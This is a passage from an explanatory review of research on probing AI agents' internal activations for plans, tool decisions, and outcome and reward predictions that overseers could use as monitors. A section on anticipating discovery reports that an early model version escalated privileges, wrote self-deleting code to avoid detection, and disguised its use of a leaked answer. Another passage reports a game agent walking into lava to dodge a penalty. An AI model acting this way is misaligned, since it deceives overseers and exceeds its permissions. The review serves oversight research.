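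The scores for long sequences are far above guessing, but guessing is a poor baseline for routes because they often continue in a straight line. Suppose that a quarter of the routes began with five moves in the same direction and that all four directions were equally common. A decoder that ignored the activations and always predicted "right" five times would score about 6%. A decoder that was also given the goal's rough location would score higher, so a fairer baseline would use the positions of the agent and the goal, which other probes in the study could locate approximately.

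The low scores aren't good evidence that the model had no plan, either. The model chose each later move in a new run, after new reasoning and with some randomness in its choice of words. It could have had a complete route in its activations at the first step and then taken a different one.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded from its activations. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been optimal on the decoded map, as if the model were navigating by an inaccurate map. Overall, though, the real grid accounted for 87% of its moves and the decoded map for 83%. Only patching every layer at once changed the model's moves. This gives little indication of where a plan might be, because it replaces nearly everything the model has computed at the token just before the answer.

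### Tool calls decided before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler choice, whether a model will call a tool at all. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which reason in writing before they answer, on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. Each prompt contained a user's request and usually a list of available tools. In some cases no tool suited the request, or the request lacked information the tool needed.

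A linear probe on activations from just before the first word of reasoning predicted the model's eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The choice decoded at the start matched the one decoded at the end more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then steered the models with the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and activations that didn't. The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the strongest steering reversed the choice.

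| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none of the choices, so the effect isn't due to general disruption. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Normally, Qwen responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning still included the mismatch between the request and the tool, but ended with the conclusion that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

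The written reasoning often justified the induced choice. Two language-model judges gave the same classification to 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of those, the classification was that Qwen had invented facts, default settings or user wishes in its reasoning. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have misunderstood why the model made the call.

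Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a decision before they begin to deliberate. Their steering results support this less strongly than they first appear to, because the researchers added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, so the vector could have directly affected the reasoning or the final answer. Adding it only before the first word of reasoning would test whether the model's state at that point is enough to determine the choice.

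Another possibility is that the probe decoded whether a suitable tool was available, rather than a decision to call one. The prompt determines whether a suitable tool is available, and this largely determines whether a competent model will make a call. A direction in the activations that represented "one of these tools fits the request" would therefore predict the choice, and steering along it could make Qwen treat a volume control as a music player. The study reports no baseline that predicts the choice from the prompt alone.

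On this reading, the prompt creates a tendency to call a tool, and the reasoning usually leaves it in place. An overseer could still use a probe for this tendency to flag a likely call before it happened. But the model could have the tendency without representing the steps that lead to the call or what the call will do. And since the early activations depend only on the prompt, they are identical every time the model answers it. If the sampled reasoning leads to a call only some of the time, a probe on those activations can at best estimate how often the model makes the call.

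Hanna and Ameisen's test could be extended to tool use with tasks in which one tool call prepares for another. Suppose a model has to search for a file's identification number before it can delete the file. Just before the model searches, the experimenter would look for a representation of the deletion and suppress it. If this stopped the search but didn't affect searches for other purposes, the model would have been searching in order to delete the file.

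## Do language-model agents represent how their task will turn out?

Researchers use "predicting the outcome" for several different predictions, and each needs its own test. Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a calendar program.

| Prediction | Example | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level | The agent usually fails on bugs like this one | Easy tasks against hard tasks |
| Run-level | This attempt will fail, though others succeed | Failed and successful attempts at the same task |
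| Action-level | This edit will break the leap-year test | Different actions from the same state |

An overseer could use a task-level prediction to decide whether to give the agent the task. The overseer would need a run-level prediction to decide whether to interrupt the agent, and an action-level prediction to decide whether to block an edit. Most outcome probes learn from labels that record only whether a whole run succeeded, and a probe can score well on those labels just by detecting how hard the task is.

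### Correctness after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested how early a probe can tell whether a model will solve a maths problem. Qwen3-8B wrote one solution to each of 1,500 problems, half of them easy and half hard. At ten points in the reasoning, David trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations for the last four tokens. After four tokens, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that used the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

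Four tokens contain almost none of the solution, so the probe was probably using information about the problem. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor given only which half a problem came from would score about 0.77. The probe detected more than that division, because it scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each half, and one solution per problem isn't enough to distinguish a hard problem from an attempt that is going wrong. David also stopped the model at 512 tokens, so the labels may partly reflect which solutions were short enough to finish.

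The probe's accuracy fell later in the reasoning, which David attributes to selection. Solutions to easy problems finish early, and most of the 566 solutions (out of 1,500) still unfinished at 512 tokens were for hard problems. Within the easy and hard halves taken separately, accuracy stayed nearly constant. This suggests that the high early accuracy depended partly on having both easy and hard problems to compare.

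### Two tasks, twenty runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving task A nine times and task B once. A predictor that ignores what happens in the runs can assign each one its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. To compute the AUROC, we compare each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones. A pair earns 1 point if the failed run has the higher predicted risk and half a point for a tie.

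| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task B | Task A | 81 | 81 |
| Task A | Task A | 9 | 4.5 |
| Task B | Task B | 9 | 4.5 |
| Task A | Task B | 1 | 0 |

The predictor earns 90 points from 100 pairs, an AUROC of 0.90. Among the 18 pairs from the same task, every comparison is a tie, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5. In general,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

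where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here $w$ is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that $w$ was about 0.0007. If a probe on those data went from guessing to perfection within tasks and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003. The pooled score therefore says almost nothing about run-level prediction, good or bad.

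*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applied the within-task measure to a reconstruction of David's experiment, using 256 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, written by a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Bulut then compared solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions. The AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points up to 512 tokens.

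The reconstruction only partly matches David's results. Its pooled AUROC dropped to about 0.55 by 32 tokens, whereas David's stayed near 0.8 past 100. Still, it shows that a score like David's can arise without any detectable run-level prediction.

A probe trained on differences between problems might overlook a weaker signal within them, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations and trained the probe again. It was still at chance after four tokens but reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32. When Bulut examined each problem separately, three of the 22 showed a strong signal after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. These three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. Evidently, a run that takes an unusual course from the start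 can be recognised within a few tokens, but most failures on hard problems could not be recognised that early.

### Coding agents and their future edits

Coding agents give a probe more data per run, since each run has dozens of steps. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 real software tasks. After each edit, they checked whether the program passed its tests. They then trained linear probes to predict that result for the current program and for the program up to 50 steps later. These are the approximate AUROCs for Laguna on the two benchmarks.

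| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the results of edits up to about 25 steps before making them. But the test result being predicted changes only when the agent edits the program, and the median run had 52 steps and two edits. The program is therefore often unchanged 25 steps later, and a probe could predict its test result without detecting anything about a future edit. A fairer baseline would predict the later test result from the current one.

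Task difficulty could explain the probes' scores at 50 steps, because it doesn't change during a run. Silva and colleagues tested the probes on new tasks, but the probes could still have learned general signs of a hard task. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes scored 0.50. But shuffling breaks the link between difficulty and outcome too, so this control can't rule out difficulty as the explanation.

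Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reused these models' runs on the 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks to test whether a model's activations predict if its run will succeed. They took the activations on the last token the agent had written after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. For each combination of turn and layer, they trained a linear probe on the 2,048 activations and tested it on tasks not used in training. They scored the probes only on tasks with both successful and failed attempts.

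The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of tests, one Qwen combination was significantly above chance, at 0.551, and no Laguna combination was. Laguna's pooled score was about 0.11 higher than its within-task score.

A baseline using only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns did better than Laguna's best activation probe on the pooled measure at every turn, by 0.029 to 0.093. After one turn, the token count largely reflects the length of the task description and the agent's first response. Within tasks, this baseline was also at chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503.

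The researchers also checked that their method could find a signal. When they gave the probe a feature that encoded the outcome, it scored 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels gave scores near chance. Probes on the same activations identified which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly. A fault in the procedure is therefore unlikely to explain the weak result. However, the Laguna experiment could reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, so it could have missed a small effect. It also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory. And the probes were trained on all tasks together, so they could score higher by detecting how difficult a task was, although Bulut's correction for this made only a small difference in maths.

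There may also be little to find so early in a run. The model chooses its words partly at random, so after three turns a mistake that will ruin the attempt may not have happened yet, and even a perfect forecaster could not foresee it. On 63,657 runs by another set of coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictions from observable behaviour improved as runs went on, with the within-task AUROC rising from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a third dataset, with 17 models, this AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weaker agents may make their mistakes earlier or more visibly, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reports that successful and failed runs of a Llama-2-7B agent in the text game ScienceWorld began to diverge at the third step.

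### Stopping runs that look doomed

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report a much more useful early signal. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in TextCraft, where an agent follows recipes to make items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimated the risk of failure, and a controller stopped the run if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue. At best, stopping runs early saved 60.2% of the tokens in TextCraft and 54.9% in WebShop. Predictors based only on observable behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round.

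Ruan and colleagues also tested their probes on new tasks, but they compared runs across tasks, so the probes may have been detecting task difficulty. Their data include eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task, which would be enough to measure within-task AUROC. Stopping runs early saves tokens either way, but an overseer who can recognise hard tasks could save even more by not starting them, and a controller that stops runs on hard tasks will mostly sacrifice the agent's rare successes there. The agents were also weak, and their failures may be easier to foresee.

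To estimate how accurate a run-level monitor would need to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget with simulated monitors of known accuracy. Stopping Laguna's runs early increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was about 0.84 at the larger budget tested and 0.93 at the smaller one. The early monitors they evaluated scored 0.50 to 0.55. Task-level information helped much more. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 162 tasks when the researchers used Laguna's success rates to help decide which to attempt, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

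A task-level prediction can also be about a choice the agent faces. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will fail a task without tools. The researchers got the labels by making each model answer without tools, then trained probes on activations from the last token of the prompt. The AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The probes predict what would happen if the model didn't use a tool, but each task has a single label, so they may again be detecting difficulty.

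### What an action will change

Testing for action-level predictions requires varying the action while keeping the state fixed. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, did this with versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to write plans. In one type of problem, Blocksworld, a robot arm picks up blocks and stacks them. The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and listed all the possible next actions, including ones the rules forbid. They then added each action separately to the plan so far, gave the result to the model, and recorded the activations on the new action's tokens.

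Linear probes distinguished allowed actions from forbidden ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores near 1 from the middle layers on. This held even for models trained only on the shortest plans, which gave almost no probability to allowed actions other than the one they chose. These models ranked every allowed action above every forbidden one in only 9% of Blocksworld tests. Their activations therefore carried information about actions they would hardly ever take. But whether an action is allowed depends on the present state, for example on whether a block has another on top of it.

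Emami and colleagues trained other probes to predict facts about the state after the action. These probes predicted perfectly whether the robot arm would be empty, but did poorly on which block would be on top of which. Whether the arm is empty can be inferred from the action's name, since the arm is full after picking up a block and empty after putting one down. Predicting how the blocks are stacked requires keeping track of blocks the action didn't touch. Emami and colleagues instead suggest that the probe for the arm is easier to train because the arm is empty about half the time. In either case, the result is at best a partial prediction of the next state and, as in *EVOKE*, only for actions the model was given.

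For coding agents, the closest equivalent is another of Silva and colleagues' probes, which predicts whether the agent's edits have broken a test that used to pass. A broken test is a side effect, like the broken vase. The probe's AUROC reached 0.75 for Laguna, but the main result concerns edits already in the program. Testing whether the agent foresaw the damage would require activations from just before the edit and a comparison between different edits to the same program.

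No published study appears to have decoded the next web page or terminal output from an ordinary agent's activations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead describes a model trained to write out the next observation from the history and the agent's action. In one example, the model predicts that a Python script will run out of memory and writes the resulting error message. An overseer could use such forecasts to check an action in advance, but they come from a model trained to make them and don't show whether the agent had made the same forecast.

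### Signs that a model anticipates discovery

Some evidence comes from the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's researchers examined runs in which early versions of the model had done something harmful or forbidden. They used features from sparse autoencoders and an *activation verbaliser*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

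Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to train the verbaliser without knowing the right description of an activation. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to preserve information about the activation.

In one run, Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that the deletion was to keep later comparisons of the files clean. But features related to strategic manipulation were active as it ran the deletion, and the verbaliser described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

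In another run, the model had been told not to look at records containing the answer to its task, but its overly broad search returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably hadn't foreseen the leak. It then used the leaked number and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. The verbaliser's text at this point included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

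This evidence is anecdotal. The researchers examined only these two cover-ups in detail and did not see this behaviour in the final version of the model. Two cases chosen because the model misbehaved can't show how often such readings come before misbehaviour or how often they appear when nothing is wrong.

It is also unclear how specific the predictions are. Avoiding detection makes sense only if someone might notice, so the readings suggest that the model represented discovery as a possibility. They don't show that it had worked out who would notice or what would happen next. In a third run, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, and the verbaliser's descriptions included "risky". That word could describe a kind of action, as difficulty describes a kind of task, without predicting what would happen in this case. Anthropic's researchers found evidence that the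 model knew the search might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but no clear evidence that it knew the search was wrong.

The verbaliser also sometimes invents details of the text the model was reading, according to Anthropic, which recommends relying on repeated themes and checking them by other methods. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the further objection that such a tool may merely reconstruct the nearby text and elaborate on it. Researchers can test this by training several copies of a model, each to conceal a different word, and giving them all the same message. If the verbaliser outputs the right word for each copy while that copy reads the message, the word can't have come from the text.

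This objection applies to the leaked-answer case because the model had already written that its margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A reader with only the transcript could have guessed that it was trying to avoid suspicion. The self-deleting code is better evidence because the model's written explanation was innocent, though the model had called its plan "sneaky" earlier in the run.

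## Is a decoded prediction about reward or about the world?

Labels that record only success or failure don't distinguish a prediction about the world from a prediction about reward, because an agent trained by reward usually earns it by succeeding. The network may contain a forecast of the world, such as "the leap-year bug will be gone", or only a forecast of the score, such as "this will earn a point".

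### Expected outcomes and their worth

The two forecasts come apart if we write reward as a weighted sum of events. Let $\phi_t$ be a list of numbers recording which events happen at step $t$, and let $w$ list what each event is worth, so that $r_t = \phi_t \cdot w$. The weights are constant, so they come out of the sum:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \phi_t \cdot w\Big] = \psi(s) \cdot w, \qquad \psi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\phi_t\Big]$$

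The entries of $\psi$ are called *successor features*. Each one is the expected number of times an event will happen, with later occurrences counting for less.

Suppose two warehouse robots carry parcels that can end up at a north door, a south door or neither. Robot A earns a point for each parcel at the north door, and robot B for each parcel at the south door. Without discounting, the successor features for one parcel are the probabilities that it ends up at each door.

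| | North door | South door | Worth $w$ | Value $\psi \cdot w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.8 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Robot B | 0.1 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

A perfect value probe would read 0.8 for both robots, although their parcels mostly go to opposite doors.

We can't tell the two forecasts apart using robot A alone, because its value in every state equals the probability that the parcel reaches the north door. Probes trained on "parcel will reach the north door" and on total reward would have identical labels, so more data from the same robot wouldn't help. Most real reward functions have more terms, but the labels still tend to rise and fall together.

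If a network encodes $\psi$ linearly, a linear probe can also decode the value $V$, because $V$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\psi$. We should therefore expect to decode value whether the network predicts outcomes or only their total value. Decoding predictions of outcomes that don't affect the reward is better evidence that the network predicts something about the world.

### Planning well with a wrong model

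An agent may not need to predict such outcomes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study which errors a world model can contain without harming the agent's plans. They start from the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Under the original definition, from 2020, a model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets. The condition becomes stricter as the sets grow, and if $v$ can be any function, only a perfect model meets it.

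The 2021 version requires only that the model assign each policy its correct value, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$. Several models can meet this requirement even when it applies to every possible policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in any such model is also best in the real environment.

As in the MuZero version of the robot with the vase, such a model could treat a broken vase and a whole one as the same once the run has ended. Even a model in which vases never break would give correct values for every policy except those that react to a breakage, such as one that stops moving when the vase breaks.

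The theorem shows that a model can be wrong about the world but still good enough for planning, not that trained models are wrong in this way. The theorem also requires the model's values to be right for a wide range of policies. If the model gets the value of just one policy wrong, and that policy is the only optimal one, the agent may miss it. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a value-equivalence error. This is consistent with how MuZero is trained, which allows but does not require its hidden states to represent the board.

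When reward depends on some fact about the world, an agent that doesn't know that fact usually earns less reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* measures reward separately from how well the hidden state can be decoded, in tasks where an agent and a random process take turns choosing symbols. In one task, the agent gets a reward if the number of 1s is even at the end, so it has to keep track of whether the count is odd or even. The study tested 103 new tasks in which no symbol leads two different states to the same next state. A linear probe failed to recover the hidden state in 86 of them, and in most of those the agent also earned little reward. Agents rarely earned high reward when the probe failed. Value equivalence is therefore mainly a concern for side effects, which the reward leaves out.

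### Recording outcomes beside the values

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that an observer can't recover expected outcomes from action values. In its example, an agent makes two choices in a row. The first leads to one of two states and earns nothing. In either state, the second choice earns 2 points or 1. Both first actions have a Q-value of 2, so an observer who sees only the Q-values can't tell which path the agent expects to take.

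They conclude that no method applied after training could provide such explanations, but the proof covers only methods that use the values alone. A probe also has access to the activations, which may contain more information. An observer with a simulator could run the agent, but that would show what actually happens rather than what the agent learned to expect.

Their remedy is to learn a second table alongside the Q-values. This *belief map* $H(s,a)$ holds the expected number of later visits to every combination of state and action. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

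$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s', a^*) - H(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state-action pair. This is the standard Q-value update with a visit in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, then multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing gives exactly the Q-value throughout training, so $H \cdot R = Q$. This has the same form as $V = \psi \cdot w$.

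For the robot with the vase, a fully trained map without discounting would assign 9 points to the last move, because the move loses 1 point and reaching the charger gains 10.

| First action | Expected visits | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Start; bottom middle with the vase broken | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Up | Start; top left; top middle; top right, all with the vase whole | −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6 |

Unlike the Q-values, the map shows that the vase breaks.

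Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, on balancing a pole on a cart and on a simulated taxi. One blackjack agent had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its map showed that it overestimated how often taking a card would put it over 21, which explained why it stopped too early. In the taxi task, the agent valued going east at 7.71 and going south at 7.08, and the maps showed that these similar values corresponded to different routes. In the pole task, the map disagreed with a simulation of the agent's behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the agent's coarse view of its position and speed, which made its predictions much less certain than those of an exact simulation.

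But the agent never uses the map to choose an action. The map shows which expected events the Q-values add up, but not whether a network computes those events when it chooses an action. The guarantee also fails for neural networks, because they start from random weights instead of zeros. The method works best in worlds with few enough states to list, though Yau and colleagues suggest predicting human concepts, such as whether a chess piece will be pinned, instead of complete states.

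### Finding reward predictions in networks

A network trained to estimate value will contain value estimates, so it is more interesting to look for them in a network that only chooses actions. In an exploratory project, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Pong with separate policy and value networks. They could find a value-like signal in the policy network using a probe trained on the value network's outputs, but they didn't measure its accuracy.

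They also tried to find value without labels. Pong is zero-sum, so a state's value for one player should be the negative of its value for the other. They trained a probe to satisfy this condition when given the same moment from both sides. The probe worked in the last layer of the value network. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Those features also flip when the players swap sides, so they satisfy the condition without being values. A reader suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing distances, to check whether a decoded signal changes as expected reward would.

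The choice of label can also make value look easier to decode than it is. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) probes for value in transformers that learn to navigate from examples in their input. The probes' error was lowest with a discount of $\gamma = 0.4$, which reduces a reward three steps away to 0.064 of its full amount. Nearly all distant states therefore have a value close to zero. According to the paper, the decoded values differ meaningfully only within one or two steps of the reward.

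In language-model agents, researchers often have to estimate the labels by sampling. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) trains linear probes to predict the values of the actions available to an agent. To estimate the value of a click on a web page, the researchers sampled 40 continuations from the model after that click. The label measures how well the click tends to turn out, but doesn't describe the page it opens.

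### Value neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that carry reward predictions. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. The probe stayed roughly as accurate with fewer than 1% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, each of which is a single number in the residual stream.

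They also looked for neurons that track *prediction error*, meaning how much each new paragraph changes the expected reward:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

If a paragraph raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is about +0.5. To get the labels, the researchers had the model finish its solution several times from the end of each paragraph. In their examples, the activity of one such neuron rose at an important step and fell when the model made a mistake. The researchers call these neurons *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. Using the signal to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step raised accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 to 72.3%, averaged over three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

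To test whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs its value neurons, the researchers set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. They did this for each of layers 2 to 5 and averaged the results.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
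| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

The value neurons clearly matter for solving these problems, but it is less clear that this is because they represent expected reward. Zeroing them in layer 5 cut accuracy to 1.2%, and zeroing any neurons that later layers depend on heavily might do similar damage. As a check, the researchers zeroed the value neurons in layer 2 and tested factual recall, which fell by 3 points on one benchmark and rose by 3.6 on another. This doesn't rule out general damage, because factual answers are usually short and damage can accumulate over a long solution. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, noting that training the probe on different solutions might select different neurons, and that many of the selected neurons might simply have unusually large activations.

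The value neurons predicted only modestly well before the model had written anything. Their AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, against 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length did better on both benchmarks. The AUROC is also computed across different questions, so difficulty may again explain much of the score.

These experiments can't distinguish a prediction about reward from one about the world, because the model earns a reward exactly when its answer is correct. "The answer will be correct" and "this will be rewarded" therefore have the same labels, as with robot A. One result suggests that the neurons are not specific to reward. Xu and colleagues ran the same procedure on the base model, before its training on reward. Of the neurons selected in either the base model or the trained one, 28% were selected in both, against 0.5% expected by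 chance. The neurons may represent difficulty or correctness, which a model could learn from ordinary text.

### Training a model with its own value probe

Reward predictions are accurate enough to be useful in training. When a language model learns by reward, the training program compares the reward for each answer with a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on that prompt, and reinforces answers that do better. The baseline normally comes from a second network about as large as the model, or from the average reward of many answers to the same prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the baseline with a linear probe on the model's activations, combined with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token.

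The POISE method samples two answers to each prompt and uses the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other, because a baseline that depended on the answer being judged would bias the training. Without this precaution, the average score on maths benchmarks was 40.7%, against 50.1% for the full method. The probe also has to keep learning, because the model's chance of success changes during training. Across 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with POISE and 56.8% with DAPO, a leading alternative that samples eight answers per prompt.

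This is good evidence that expected reward is easy to read from a language model's activations. But the probe learns to predict the average reward for a prompt, not the result of a particular attempt. In the terms used for coding agents, this is a task-level prediction. The probe can make it without any information about what a correct answer would contain.

### Tests that separate reward from outcome

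An experimenter can tell the two kinds of prediction apart by changing the reward while keeping the outcome fixed, or changing the outcome while keeping the reward fixed. In the vase example, this requires two robots, one trained with no penalty for breakage and one with a penalty of 1 point. With the penalty, the direct route still earns 7 points, more than the 6 for going around, so both robots go right twice, whatever the vase is made of.

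| Vase | Penalty for breakage | Correct outcome reading | Correct value reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porcelain | None | Broken | 8 |
| Steel | None | Whole | 8 |
| Porcelain | 1 point | Broken | 7 |
| Steel | 1 point | Whole | 8 |

If a probe decodes a prediction about the vase, its output should depend on the vase's material and not on whether breaking it is penalised. A value probe's output should change only when the penalised robot is about to break the porcelain vase. Changing the penalty while a trained robot is running wouldn't distinguish the two, because the robot doesn't observe its reward rule and its activations would stay the same. With a language-model agent, the experimenter could state the rule in the prompt.

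Researchers have run parts of this design. Chung and colleagues added a blue square to Sokoban. Stepping on it had no effect on reward, and only explicit plans helped to predict whether the agent would do so. A signal can also match the outcome more closely than it matches the value. For example, the path activity in the Sokoban network leaves out the penalty for each step.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited the state of an agent's world and observed how its value estimate changed. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They added or removed a diamond and a pickaxe in saved states, leaving everything else unchanged. In 95.61% of cases, the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present. Similar tests gave 87.67% for iron,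 which requires a stone pickaxe, and 99.31% for plants, which the agent can eat only when they are ripe.

The diamond result is weaker than it looks. A value network that simply added 0.5 for any diamond and 0.2 for any pickaxe would also give its highest estimate when both were present, without having learned that one requires the other. A stricter test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when there is a diamond:

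$$\left[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{diamond only})\right] - \left[V(\text{pickaxe only}) - V(\text{neither})\right] > 0$$

Naderi and colleagues do have some evidence for this. Extra items in the inventory generally lower the estimate, since they indicate that the agent has already collected many of the available rewards. But a pickaxe raises the estimate next to a diamond, so its effect there can't be explained by its being one more item. Even so, the network may have learned only that this combination leads to a point, not what the world will look like after the diamond is gone.

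The same agent shows how little we can learn from a value estimate about what happens next. Late in a game, its estimates are close to zero, which would fit either a long, uneventful survival or an early death. The agent ended 69% of games by walking into lava, which avoids the penalty for losing health. It stopped walking into lava after the researchers retrained it with a 2-point penalty for death.

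Retraining also allows a more direct test. An experimenter trains a probe on robot A to predict whether a parcel will reach the north door, then retrains the robot to deliver to the south door until it behaves like robot B. The probe should now read 0.1 if it decodes a prediction about the north door, but still read 0.8 if it decodes value. Retraining may rearrange the activations and make the old probe unreliable, so as a control, the experimenter should give another copy of robot A the same amount of extra training on the original reward.

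*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) comes close to this test. The researchers trained language models to walk through mazes made of emoji chosen to have no emotional meaning, with one emoji rewarded and another punished. They found directions in the activations associated with each. Adding the punishment direction to the activations during unrelated tasks made the models more likely to produce words about failure and to describe themselves negatively. When the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji and trained new models, the effects depended on which emoji was rewarded or punished in training, not on the emoji themselves.

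This is evidence of a general signal for how well things are going, separate from any particular outcome. Researchers still dispute what the signal represents. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that such experiments don't adequately distinguish states like pleasure and displeasure from preferences or judgements of value. The experiments also don't establish whether the models predict which tile they will reach. No published experiment seems to have tracked a reward probe and an outcome probe through the same retraining.

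### When the measurement is wrong

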